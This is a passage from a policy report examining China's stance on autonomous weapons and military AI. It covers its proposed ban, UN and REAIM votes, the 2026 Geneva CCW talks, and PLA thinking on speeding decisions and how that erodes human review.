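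This is a strong argument against a very broad ban, but it does not justify one as narrow as China's. States could exempt missile defences and still prohibit, for example, weapons that hunt people without supervision, but not if the ban covers only weapons that have every feature on a list.

Mako takes the "mature" conditions that Beijing wants before any binding treaty to mean agreement on definitions and scope. Requiring that agreement first also lets a government that does not want a treaty delay one indefinitely by objecting to the definitions. This does not prove that China is stalling, but its position would look the same from outside if it were.

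China's earlier view points to a stricter standard. In 2016, China wrote that autonomous weapons cannot make proportionate decisions, and in 2022 that acceptable ones must comply with the principle of proportionality. If both statements are right, an autonomous weapon is acceptable only where a person has already made that judgment, perhaps by sending it to a stretch of desert with no civilians. The 2022 paper does not mention the earlier doubt. It is more hopeful, and presents military AI as something that should reduce casualties and protect civilians. Image recognition improved a great deal between 2016 and 2022, but that does little to help a weapon judge how many civilian lives a military gain is worth, as proportionality requires.

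### What binds the PLA at home?

China wrote that countries should decide on their own measures for weapons in the acceptable class, "based on their own national situation". Nearly every autonomous weapon the PLA might want belongs to that class or falls between it and the unacceptable class. The practical limits on the PLA are therefore mostly those China sets for itself, and no published Chinese law or regulation appears to limit autonomy in weapons.

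The *Law of China on National Defense* (2020), passed by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, does not mention autonomy or AI, though it would be the obvious place for a rule on autonomy. It requires the state to supply weapons that are advanced, reliable and easy to operate and maintain. It uses "controllable" to describe the development of the defence industry, where the word probably means independent of foreign suppliers. The law empowers the Central Military Commission to issue military regulations, so the commission could write rules on autonomy at any time.

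The law also commits China to observing its treaties. Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026), reads Article 70 as bringing China's obligations under the law of war into its domestic law. Article 70 is slightly narrower, because it concerns treaties that China observes in its "military relations with foreign countries". There is also no treaty on autonomous weapons for it to enforce. In November 2026 the CCW's members agreed to hold more talks and left open whether any future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

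### Legal review of new weapons

One treaty obligation does bind China now. China joined Additional Protocol I in 1983, and Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances" (reproduced in the International Committee of the Red Cross's casebook). The duty begins during development, which China excluded from the ban it proposed in 2018.

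A review of this kind could also handle the jammed munition better than the five features can. Reviewers might find that the PLA could lawfully use it against warships on the open sea but not against vehicles near a town. They would have good reason to reject a weapon that keeps learning, because it would soon differ from the one they examined.

Two Chinese scholars, Li Qiang and Xie Dan, argued in the ICRC's *Legal regulation of AI weapons under international humanitarian law* (2019) that humanitarian law covers all AI weapons without exception. They wanted states to provide legal advisers for the people who design and program the weapons, and to develop national laws and procedures, particularly for transparency. They expected countries with advanced AI to set an example. Senior commanders and officials who decide to use a fully autonomous weapon should, in their view, be criminally responsible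 for serious violations. They also favoured prohibiting highly lethal autonomous weapons in both national and international law, but conceded that their argument for this was ethical rather than legal.

China has not set much of an example on transparency. Mako reports that it does not publish detailed procedures for its weapons reviews, and little is public about legal vetting early in design. So outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese military lawyers have ever changed or rejected an AI weapon. Mako adds that other major powers also share little about the autonomous weapons they are building.

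In 2016, when China was arguing for a treaty, it considered such reviews inadequate. It wrote that they vary from state to state and that their evaluations have "no binding legal force". The criticism had some merit, but without a treaty, such a review is the main international check on a new Chinese weapon before the PLA fields it.

### Testing, training and civilian rules

The PLA does have general rules for testing equipment, and Xi approved new ones in 2022. According to Chan's *China's military 'gets final say on weapons' with new combat-readiness rules*, they raised the requirements for performance and quality and gave the PLA more influence over design. The EurAsian Times reported that they run to 56 articles in 11 chapters. Neither report mentions autonomy. Performance tests could show whether a drone finds and hits its target, but an army also needs to know whether the drone breaks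 off an attack when ordered to. Public accounts do not show whether the PLA requires tests for this.

The United States has published its policy on autonomous weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 (2012, updated in 2023). The directive requires these weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and orders realistic testing and legal review, as Mako and Al-Thani describe. "Appropriate" has no fixed meaning and may allow very little human involvement in some missions, but outsiders can still read the directive and ask whether a particular weapon meets it.

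The PLA may well have rules that it has not released. The Jamestown Foundation reported that the PLA did not publish the full text of its regulations on military theory work, so analysts had to reconstruct the contents from press releases and articles. Cranny-Evans, Cociani and Dominguez also found very few details of the PLA's equipment procurement regulations (*China introduces new military equipment procurement regulations*). An unpublished order on autonomous weapons might bind Chinese officers tightly, but it would do little to reassure anyone else, and foreign governments could not cite it if the PLA broke it.

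Training is also hard to assess. In 2022 China wrote that the people who develop and use acceptable autonomous weapons must receive "comprehensive and systematic training" and observe ethics and the relevant laws. Outsiders would need a syllabus, or accounts from officers who had taken the courses, to judge this training or the ethics education that the 2025 white paper mentions. Allen wrote in 2022 that the United States knew very little about how seriously the PLA took ethics in its use of AI, how robust its testing was, or what procedures it had for preventing accidents.

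China's civilian AI rules are unlikely to hold the PLA to these promises. Because the PLA stands outside the government, a ministry's rule does not by itself govern the PLA's own systems. China's 2023 measures on generative AI, for example, apply to services for the public in mainland China. The Data Security Law of 2021 leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission.

The PLA's habits may restrain it more than any of these rules. Kania thought it unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons, partly because the technology was still brittle in 2018 and partly because Chinese commanders prefer centralized control. They hesitate to give much freedom to human subordinates, let alone machines, and the Party needs an army that obeys it. That makes it plausible that the PLA will want weapons it can stop. Kania also thought the PLA less averse than others to having a person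 supervise a weapon without directly controlling it. Such supervision would be enough for the munition in the valley while its radio link worked. Once the enemy had jammed the link, a commander who wanted central control would have to choose between a munition that abandons its attack and one that continues unsupervised.

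## How has China voted and negotiated?

Since 2023 other governments have repeatedly asked China to sign, vote on or agree to texts on military AI. China endorsed one international declaration and declined the next two. It abstained on the first UN resolution about autonomous weapons and did not vote against the latest one. In November 2026, when Russia stopped the CCW from opening treaty negotiations, China was reportedly among the countries willing to have a new treaty. None of these texts would have placed a legal duty on the PLA, so China could have accepted them all while giving up little, which makes its refusals harder to explain than its agreements.

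### The REAIM summits

Medium-sized powers run the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). According to Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, the Netherlands started them in The Hague in 2023, South Korea and Singapore hosted the second in Seoul in 2024, and Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Each summit produced a non-binding document for governments to endorse.

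More than 50 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the 2023 "Call to Action", according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. Horowitz and Kahn describe the usual REAIM commitments as common sense, such as using military AI in compliance with humanitarian law. China had already asked all countries to do this in its 2021 position paper, so it conceded nothing by endorsing the call.

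In 2024 more than 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action". The blueprint called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but this was probably not why China withheld its endorsement, because two months later Xi agreed with President Joe Biden that people should keep control of that decision. Some press reports have since confused which documents China endorsed. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters story, implies that China stayed out of the first document as well as the second.

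The 2026 document, "Pathways to Action", has 20 principles. Governments that endorse it affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command. They also recognize the importance of risk assessments, robust testing and training for operators, and agree to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". On 5 February, the last day of the summit, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it, Dawn reported. RSIS counted 40 endorsers on 26 February, and by 5 July the list on the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) page had 45. China, the United States and Russia are not on the list.

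China would have had to concede very little to join the countries that signed. Its own papers already call for human responsibility and for training the people who use autonomous weapons. The clause on sharing information has an exception broad enough to let any government keep its procedures secret. Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, told the summit that China would "maintain policy transparency", according to the Foreign Ministry's readout, which Geopolitechs translated. Li added that standards should rest on broad consensus, with the UN playing its due role. In the readout, Li did not explain why China would not sign.

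Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, the city Party committee's newspaper, did offer an explanation. Jin called the phrase "responsible use" vague and wrote that the declaration did nothing to offset the lead of countries that developed the technology first, and that it could entrench Western dominance and restrict developing countries. Jin also wrote that China is catching up quickly in military AI and needs room to research, develop and deploy it without unreasonable constraints.

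Jin's reasons are somewhat inconsistent. A declaration too vague to have practical force is unlikely to hold back an army that is catching up. Perhaps Jin worries that other governments would interpret the vague words and then accuse China of breaking them, which is a reasonable fear for a country with many critics. The point about developing countries is weaker. Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Senegal, the Philippines and Pakistan, one of China's closest military partners, all endorsed the document, although most of the 45 endorsers are European.

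The admission about catching up is the most useful part of Jin's article because it directly states what this report calls pressure. But Jin is a newspaper reporter and does not speak for the Foreign Ministry. Jin also applied much the same reasoning to the Americans, accusing Washington of staying out to preserve its ambiguity about autonomous weapons and avoid transparency, while presenting itself as a responsible user of AI. Foreign critics make nearly the same accusation against Beijing.

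Jin and the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, both compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from restraint but each fears being the only one to show it. Brekelmans told Reuters that Russia and China were moving very fast, and that this made it urgent both to develop military AI and to work on using it responsibly.

China signed the 2023 REAIM document, the most general of the three, and declined the next two. It still sent delegations to the later summits, so its objection cannot be to the summits as such. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the 2026 process, told Reuters that some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. China's record fits that explanation, but politics may have mattered as much. Several delegates blamed the low number of signatures on tensions between Washington and its European allies, and Horowitz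 and Kahn noticed that the American and Chinese delegations were both much smaller than in Seoul.

### Votes in the General Assembly

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so a government that dislikes a resolution can only vote against it, abstain or skip the vote. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on each draft before the full Assembly does. The Assembly's resolutions are recommendations, even when nearly every country supports them.

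The committee voted on the first resolution on autonomous weapons on 1 November 2023. China abstained, along with Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The United States voted in favour and Russia voted against.

The resolution was mild. The Assembly expressed concern that autonomous weapons might start an arms race or make wars more likely, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views in a report. China had itself warned in 2016 that such weapons would make wars more frequent, so it is hard to see why it could not support that concern.

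China may have abstained because it shared other states' concerns about the draft, including that it could move the discussion out of the CCW's expert group. Russia's delegate argued that this group was the only suitable forum and that moving the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. Iran also wanted to keep the work there, and complained that the draft did not define the weapons. The United States voted yes but opposed any parallel process that would undermine the CCW. China also abstained on a paragraph that referred to a Human Rights Council resolution on military technology, although by April 2025 it was including human rights in its own submission on military AI.

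The table gives the First Committee's votes in the order for, against, abstaining. "Not named" means the tallies published by two campaign groups, Reaching Critical Will and Stop Killer Robots, give totals without listing countries.

| Resolution | Main request or subject | Committee vote | China's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241, autonomous weapons (2023) | A UN report on governments' views | 164–5–8 | Abstained |
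| 79/62, autonomous weapons (2024) | Consultations in New York, open to all states | 161–3–13 | Not named |
| 80/57, autonomous weapons (2025) | CCW to finish the elements of an instrument | 156–5–8 | Not named |
| Text of 29 October 2026, autonomous weapons | CCW to move on to negotiations | 163–5–9 | Not against |
| 79/239, military AI (2024) | Governments' views on military AI | 165–2–6 | Not named |
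| 80/58, military AI (2025) | A three-day exchange in Geneva | 163–5–5 | Not named |
| 80/23, AI in nuclear command (2025) | Risks of AI in nuclear command systems | 115–8–44 | Against or abstained |

The resolutions on autonomous weapons have slowly become more demanding each year. According to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), a few heavily armed states, which it does not name, weakened the 2024 draft before the vote. The 2024 resolution set up consultations, which 96 states attended in New York in May 2025. That November the committee called on the CCW's members to finish their expert work "with a view to future negotiation", the campaign reported in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

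China explained its vote on the 2025 text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Governments explain votes of every kind, so this does not show how China voted. The UN library's record for the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), lists China and Russia among twelve additional sponsors. If that were right, China would have moved from abstaining to sponsoring in two years.

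The library's list of additional sponsors is almost certainly wrong, so it is poor evidence that China supported the resolution. Russia was one of the countries that demanded a vote on the text, which a sponsor would be unlikely to do. Five of the "additional" sponsors, including Mexico and Colombia, had already sponsored the draft in committee. The library also cites the record of the Assembly's 51st meeting for the sponsors, but the Assembly adopted the resolution at its 52nd, so a cataloguer may have copied the names from a different resolution.

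The October 2026 text was the most ambitious, because it called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations" on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* by Løvold (2026), who covers the talks for the newsletter Spoiler Alert. The article does not give the other countries' votes, but China was not among the five opponents, so it voted yes, abstained or did not vote. A yes would be a change from 2023, since this text asked for much more, while an abstention would leave China roughly where it began. Either would make China less opposed than the United States or Russia.

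China has probably supported the UN resolutions that cover military AI as a whole. Only eight countries did not support the first resolution in committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024), and only ten did not support the second. China does not appear among the countries that called for votes on the resolutions or explained how they voted. It also took part in the processes the resolutions set up, sending its views in April 2025 and speaking at the Geneva exchange in June 2026. RSIS notes that the Netherlands and South Korea, which launched REAIM, sponsored both resolutions. This is some evidence that China is more comfortable with these countries' ideas when they come through the UN than through REAIM.

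According to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state either voted against Mexico's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command systems or abstained, so China did not vote for it. The United Nations transcript *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records Egypt's delegate regretting that the nuclear powers had "elected to turn their back" despite Mexico's efforts to find common ground.

China's vote does not show that it wants machines to control its warheads, given what Xi had told Biden a year earlier. Other countries had reservations too. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, abstained because it wanted more balance between the risks and opportunities of AI. Switzerland voted yes but thought the text did not address the issues specific to human control of nuclear weapons. Still, China tells all countries that weapons must remain under human control, but it did not support Mexico's proposal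 to discuss this for nuclear weapons.

China could have been more obstructive on AI, but it mostly chose not to make its objections visible. In 2025 the United States and Russia each demanded votes on all three AI texts, and Iran demanded votes on two. China demanded none, although it demanded votes on Japan's nuclear disarmament resolution in the same session.

### Geneva, November 2026

The most consequential decision was due at the CCW, whose members must agree unanimously. In 2023 they told their expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", leaving open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group's Dutch chair turned this into a draft known as the rolling text. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to begin negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at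 CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reported that 76 states supported negotiations a year later, 70 of them CCW members.

The Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, gave supporters of a treaty on AI weapons a chance to start negotiations. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. China was not a sponsor. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, offered a slower timetable, with 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

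*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which follows the text almost hour by hour, reports that Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day. A clear majority supported Schialer's timetable early in the week. By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, which mark wording that diplomats have not agreed, and "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday someone suggested a "framework protocol", which hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then retreated to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

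At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. An hour and a half later, both had been removed from the text. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding what the instrument would contain or whether it would be binding.

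Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, and CNA also names both. Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering in bad faith but thought the Americans were looking for wording that everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report. The Americans were still reluctant to accept a binding protocol, and proposed taking five years to settle a mandate. They also mentioned that Xi and President Donald Trump had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that same week.

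The evidence about China's part in the talks is thin. Bot Mutiny's summary lists China and Iran, along with European and NATO states, among those that "expressed support or willingness for a new protocol". Løvold's account does not mention China. Neither source describes China as obstructing the talks or trying to change Russia's mind.

"Support or willingness" is too loose a category to show how firmly China supported a protocol, or what it wanted the protocol to prohibit. The same summary describes France and Germany as resisting a binding law and preferring a non-binding agreement, yet as European NATO members they also belong to the group that was supposedly willing. Two weeks earlier, Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had listed both among 50 states calling for a strict negotiating mandate.

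If the report is broadly right, China was at least consistent. It first asked for a protocol in 2016 and has never formally dropped the ban it proposed in 2022. It may even have moved slightly towards negotiations since October 2025, when it would support them only "when the conditions are mature". But China gave up nothing by being willing to negotiate in November 2026, because Russia had shown from the first day that it would block a treaty. China may also want a very different protocol from Austria's, because China's five-feature definition covers so few weapons.

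### Beside Washington and Moscow

Russia has been the most consistent of the three powers. In 2023 its delegate opposed any binding instrument or moratorium, and argued that autonomous weapons can be more effective than human operators and make fewer mistakes. Russia voted against the 2023 and 2026 resolutions, then refused to accept even the word "negotiate". It has promised little on this subject, so critics have less to hold against it.

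The United States has changed its position more than either of the others. It endorsed the REAIM documents of 2023 and 2024 and voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons. In 2026 it declined the REAIM document, voted against the General Assembly's text and resisted a binding protocol in Geneva. The Guardian reported before the conference that the United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law. It had also led the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a separate set of voluntary commitments. Horowitz and Kahn now suggest that REAIM take over some of the declaration's work helping other armies, because the United States is stepping back.

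China looks more open to a treaty than the other two countries. It is the only one of the three that has proposed a legal ban, and it did not vote against the 2026 resolution. Its record on voluntary measures was worse than the American one until this year, when both countries refused the same document. Voluntary measures can matter more in the short run because they deal with testing, training and chains of command, which an army can change now. China has been more willing to discuss a future law on autonomous weapons than to endorse practical steps of this kind.

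### A veto, or rules for everyone?

China wants the rules on military AI to come from the UN, with broad agreement among states. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, and its 128 members last agreed a new protocol in 2003. Critics see the consensus rule as a way to prevent any new rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none".

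A serious argument for China's position is that a treaty on autonomous weapons would do little for soldiers or civilians in a war between major powers that had not joined it. China, Russia and the United States have not joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. Its supporters negotiated it outside the CCW because the consensus rule there had produced only partial limits. Countries that support new rules on autonomous weapons can share this concern. Egypt voted for the 2023 resolution, but at the same meeting its delegate criticized the treaties on mines and cluster munitions because states had negotiated them outside the UN. Supporters of the mine treaty reply that it led many countries to destroy their stocks and made mines harder to defend in public, even for governments that never signed.

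China's argument for universal rules does not, however, support negotiating them in the CCW. All 193 members of the General Assembly can vote there, whereas the Geneva conference excluded several countries that had not joined the convention, and on the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair in protest. If China mainly cared about including everyone, it would have reason to prefer the Assembly, or at least to welcome talks there. In the CCW, unlike the Assembly, nobody can outvote a military power. China may value that protection because a state that expects to obey a rule wants a say in writing it, but the protection is just as useful to a state that would like the talks to continue without result.

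China has not yet had to show which kind of state it is. By the available accounts, Russia used its veto in Geneva, so China did not need to. To tell which kind China is, outsiders would need to see it take a position when no other state was going to block the outcome.

Under Article 8 of the convention, any state can propose in writing that members negotiate a new protocol, and the UN Secretary-General must then ask every member for its view. If a majority of at least 65 members agrees, the UN convenes a negotiating conference open to all countries (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The 70 members that already support negotiations would be enough, provided they were willing to go ahead without Russia and the United States, but the procedure would not guarantee that they could adopt a treaty. China would have to decide how to answer the Secretary-General.

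## What does the Chinese military want from AI?

The PLA wants AI mainly so that it can find targets, make decisions and strike faster than the American armed forces. Xi Jinping has ordered this, and Chinese officers and scholars have explained why in textbooks, newspapers and journals. Many of these writers describe the same dangers that China's diplomats cite when they ask for restraint, but they usually conclude that the PLA needs better AI.

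### Orders from the top

China's State Council Information Office made the government's case for intelligentization in its 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*. It wrote that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon" and that China would "speed up the development of intelligent military", which presumably means building AI into the forces. Its reasons were mostly about falling behind. It said the PLA had not finished mechanizing, faced a growing "technological generation gap" and still lagged "far behind the world's leading militaries". It also accused the United States of pursuing "absolute military superiority", which is similar to the absolute advantage that China later asked all countries not to seek.

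Six years later the same office declared that China does not engage in any AI arms race. The two texts do not strictly contradict each other, because an army can try to catch up without trying to lead. But the PLA's most ambitious goal is to match or exceed American capabilities by mid-century, according to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND. An army with that goal has to watch its rival closely, so it is hard to accept that China builds only to its own requirements.

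The most authoritative order came from Xi at the Party congress in October 2022. He called for "accelerating the development of unmanned intelligent combat forces", in the translation Yuan quotes, as well as a stronger strategic deterrent and better information networks. The sentence sets no condition on how much control people must keep over the unmanned forces.

Xi told the 2017 congress to speed up intelligentization, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The study also quotes the 2021–2025 national five-year plan, which directed the military to "accelerate integrated development" of mechanization, networks and AI. This means a unit still short of modern vehicles should not wait for them before adopting AI. In March 2025, Xi urged PLA delegates to the national legislature to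 develop "new quality combat power" faster. One general explained this slogan as a call for more research in fields such as AI and big data.

The PLA's National Defense University gave a longer account in *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook it revised in 2020. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, which includes a machine translation in its *In Their Own Words* series, describes the book as a "capstone document" on China's current strategy. Mayer (2025), a doctoral student, writes in the short commentary *Codifying intelligentized warfare* that the book presents AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions, without giving subordinates more freedom. Mayer sees the 2020 edition as the point at which intelligentized warfare became doctrine.

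In 2021 the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American think tank, wrote in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* that the PLA had not adopted a definition of intelligentization, "let alone a formal plan". In 2024 Bresnick found that the PLA had still released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and thought it was keeping the definitions vague on purpose. Officers know that their leaders want AI quickly, but the published texts leave them a lot of room to decide what it should do.

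### How the PLA expects AI to win

Chinese officers often describe combat using the OODA loop, a model from American military theory. Each side observes, orients itself (works out what its observations mean), decides and acts, then starts again. The side that completes the loop faster can force its opponent to keep reacting to a situation that has already changed. Major General Zeng Haiqing, whom Wang and colleagues quote, wrote that intelligent combat systems would shorten the loop and make "instant kills" possible. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a 2021 report by the American research organisation CNA, found the same expectation among Chinese writers, some of whom also thought AI would increase the advantage of moving first.

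The PLA's theorists write more about AI that helps commanders decide than about AI that operates weapons. Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, surveyed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory published in 2023 by the PLA Daily, the Central Military Commission's official newspaper. He reports in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) that 132 of them referred to military AI. Forty dealt with decision-making, 27 with unmanned weapons, 14 with influencing people's minds and ten with awareness of the battlefield. China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons therefore wouldn't cover the use of AI that these writers discuss most.

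Chinese strategists also hope to use AI to paralyse an enemy without destroying all its forces. They think of a modern army as a "system of systems", a network of sensors, command posts, communication links and weapons. If a missile battery loses its link to the radar, it still has all its missiles, but its crew no longer knows where to aim them. AI could search huge amounts of data for such weak links, including some that no human analyst would notice. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, describes the ultimate goal as adapting China's network faster than the enemy can adapt its own.

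The PLA also wants AI to compensate for weaknesses in its officers, a reason that applies much less to the Americans. China has not fought a war in over four decades, and PLA writers complain about the "five incapables": their officers struggle to judge a situation, understand what their superiors intend, make their own decisions, deploy forces and handle surprises. AI could advise weak commanders or give them realistic enemies to practise against. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, adds that simulated battles would produce training data for a future "command brain", though Chinese researchers regard this as a distant goal.

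Some PLA Daily writers believe that AI might not need human experience of war. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, then beat an earlier program that had learned from human games. The analogy is weak because Go has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, so a program can practise on the actual game. An AI learning to fight a war would have to practise in a simulation, which contains only what its designers thought to include. The PLA lacks combat experience, so it may not know what it has left out.

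Nouwens also suggests a political motive. If corruption continues among senior officers, China's leaders might use AI in command posts to bypass disloyal generals. This is speculation, published in October 2025, but the idea has become a little more plausible since the purges of 2026 left the Central Military Commission with two active members. Using AI this way would also change whom "human control" is supposed to restrain, because China's leaders would be using the AI partly to control their own officers.

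Much of what the PLA wants from AI is help with logistics and maintenance. Army, navy and air force units have all reported using AI to manage warehouses, and PLA researchers are working on software that predicts when equipment will fail or how much fuel aircraft will need. Chinese media cover this work in more detail than they cover AI in weapons. Warehouse software raises few questions about human control, so the PLA's total use of AI would be a poor measure of whether it is keeping China's promises.

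### One decision, from detection to firing

Faster decisions make human control harder because people need time to check things. Suppose a PLA missile battery on the coast picks up a ship on its radar during a war. Someone has to identify the ship, track it, guess its intentions, choose a weapon, and decide whether to fire. Wang and colleagues found Chinese research on using AI for each of these steps, including software that recognizes targets, predicts what an unmanned craft is about to do, and plans the firing.

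Suppose also that the whole process takes twenty minutes without AI, and that the officer in charge spends four of them reviewing the decision. He compares the radar track with a drone's video, looks for fishing boats nearby, considers whether a strike would do excessive harm to civilians, and calls his superior if he is unsure. If AI cuts all the other steps from sixteen minutes to one, the same four-minute review goes from a fifth of the total time to four-fifths. A commander who wants to fire sooner can then save at most one more minute without shortening the review.

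The table shows what could happen as the commander shortens the review. The times are illustrative.

| Time for review | What the officer can still do | What he is really deciding |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | Compare sensors, look for civilians, weigh the harm, call a superior | Whether to attack this ship |
| 1 minute | Check one other sensor | Whether the software has identified the ship correctly |
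| 20 seconds | Look at the software's picture and its confidence score | Whether he generally trusts the software |
| 2 seconds | Press a button, or not | Almost nothing |

The check on civilian harm is one of the first to disappear, because it is slow and needs information from outside the battery. With twenty seconds, about as long as operators of Israel's Lavender system often took, the officer can catch an obvious mistake but not a subtle one. With two seconds, he can still stop the weapon in theory, which is part of China's own test for an acceptable weapon, but he has no time to find a reason to. The decision is really made by whoever set the rules beforehand, perhaps by authorizing the battery to fire at anything that looks like a warship inside a certain area. Deciding in advance may be reasonable when defending a ship against incoming missiles on the open sea, but it would be reckless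 in a strait full of fishing boats and ferries.

Large numbers of drones, like speed, leave a person less time for each decision. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology had tested software that lets one person control more than 200 drones, on tasks such as reconnaissance of several targets. If each of 200 drones proposed one target an hour, the operator would have eighteen seconds to consider each target, even if they did nothing else.

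In January 2025, two writers from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, the part of the PLA that faces Taiwan, described a faster process in the PLA Daily. They called it "order-dispatch", and it works much like a ride-hailing app assigning drivers to passengers. Someone issues a list of targets in real time, and the software compares the available weapons, assigns the strikes and ends by "autonomously closing the kill chain", as Wang and colleagues translate it. The writers call this a decision-support system. But if "autonomously" means that nobody has to approve each strike, the software decides which weapon attacks which target and when, and people control only the list.

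The example ignores that AI can also give people more time. If an enemy missile will arrive in ten minutes and the crew needs eight to detect it and plot its course, the commander has two minutes to think. If AI does the crew's work in one minute, he has nine. The same software can therefore strengthen or weaken human control, depending on whether the army uses the extra time to think or shoots sooner. But the PLA texts mostly praise AI for letting an army shoot sooner. An army that expects its enemy to shoot early would also be reluctant to wait.

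This is an example of pressure, but not yet of a breach. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussions of using AI to speed up the loop, and no evidence of "concrete applications or publicized outcomes". They also thought existing AI was much better at observing and identifying than at making tactical decisions in a confusing battle. That assessment describes the AI of late 2025, which has improved quickly since, so the officer's job may not be safe for long.

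### What the PLA doubts

Chinese military writers are aware of these problems. Several PLA Daily articles in Takagi's survey warn that combat could outpace political leaders and turn a crisis into an unintended war.

Bresnick's CSET study, the most careful account of such doubts, covers articles published from 2020 to 2022 in CNKI, a large Chinese database of academic journals. Bresnick searched for titles and abstracts that combined AI with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability", read the 130 relevant articles and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA-affiliated authors wrote 20 of the 59, arms-industry researchers 16 and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation. The obstacles concerned trust, data, cyber security, sensors, communications, technical standards and testing.

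The writers complained that AI was hard to trust because it could not explain its recommendations and small changes in its surroundings could confuse it. Some wrote that it could not make value judgements or tell combatants from civilians. China's diplomats made a similar argument in 2016, when they denied that autonomous weapons could make proportionate decisions. Other writers worried that soldiers would trust AI too much, or that people would lose control of it and a conflict would escalate.

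The data problem comes partly from China's long peace, which has left the PLA with no recent combat data of its own. Its exercises are less intense than real battles, and some of its records exist only on paper, so they can't be used to train software. Even data from a real war would be hard to label correctly, because the enemy would be trying to deceive the sensors. A system that has learned from exercises might therefore perform well in peacetime but fail when a war starts.

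Testing could reveal such failures, but the writers doubted that the PLA's testing was good enough. They pointed out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, that tests are expensive and sometimes dangerous, and that the PLA lacked common testing standards. They also wanted the PLA to test each drone alone and then in a swarm. These complaints are some of the best public evidence about how the PLA tests AI, and they give reason for concern.

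Most of the writers Bresnick cites thought that AI and other new technologies could make war between major powers more likely by encouraging pre-emptive strikes and arms races. They still favoured developing these technologies, because they saw them as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war. Their doubts sometimes led them to recommend more autonomy. For example, some who worried that an enemy would jam the links to Chinese drones wanted drones that depend less on those links. Such drones would solve the jamming problem but make China's promise of human control harder to keep.

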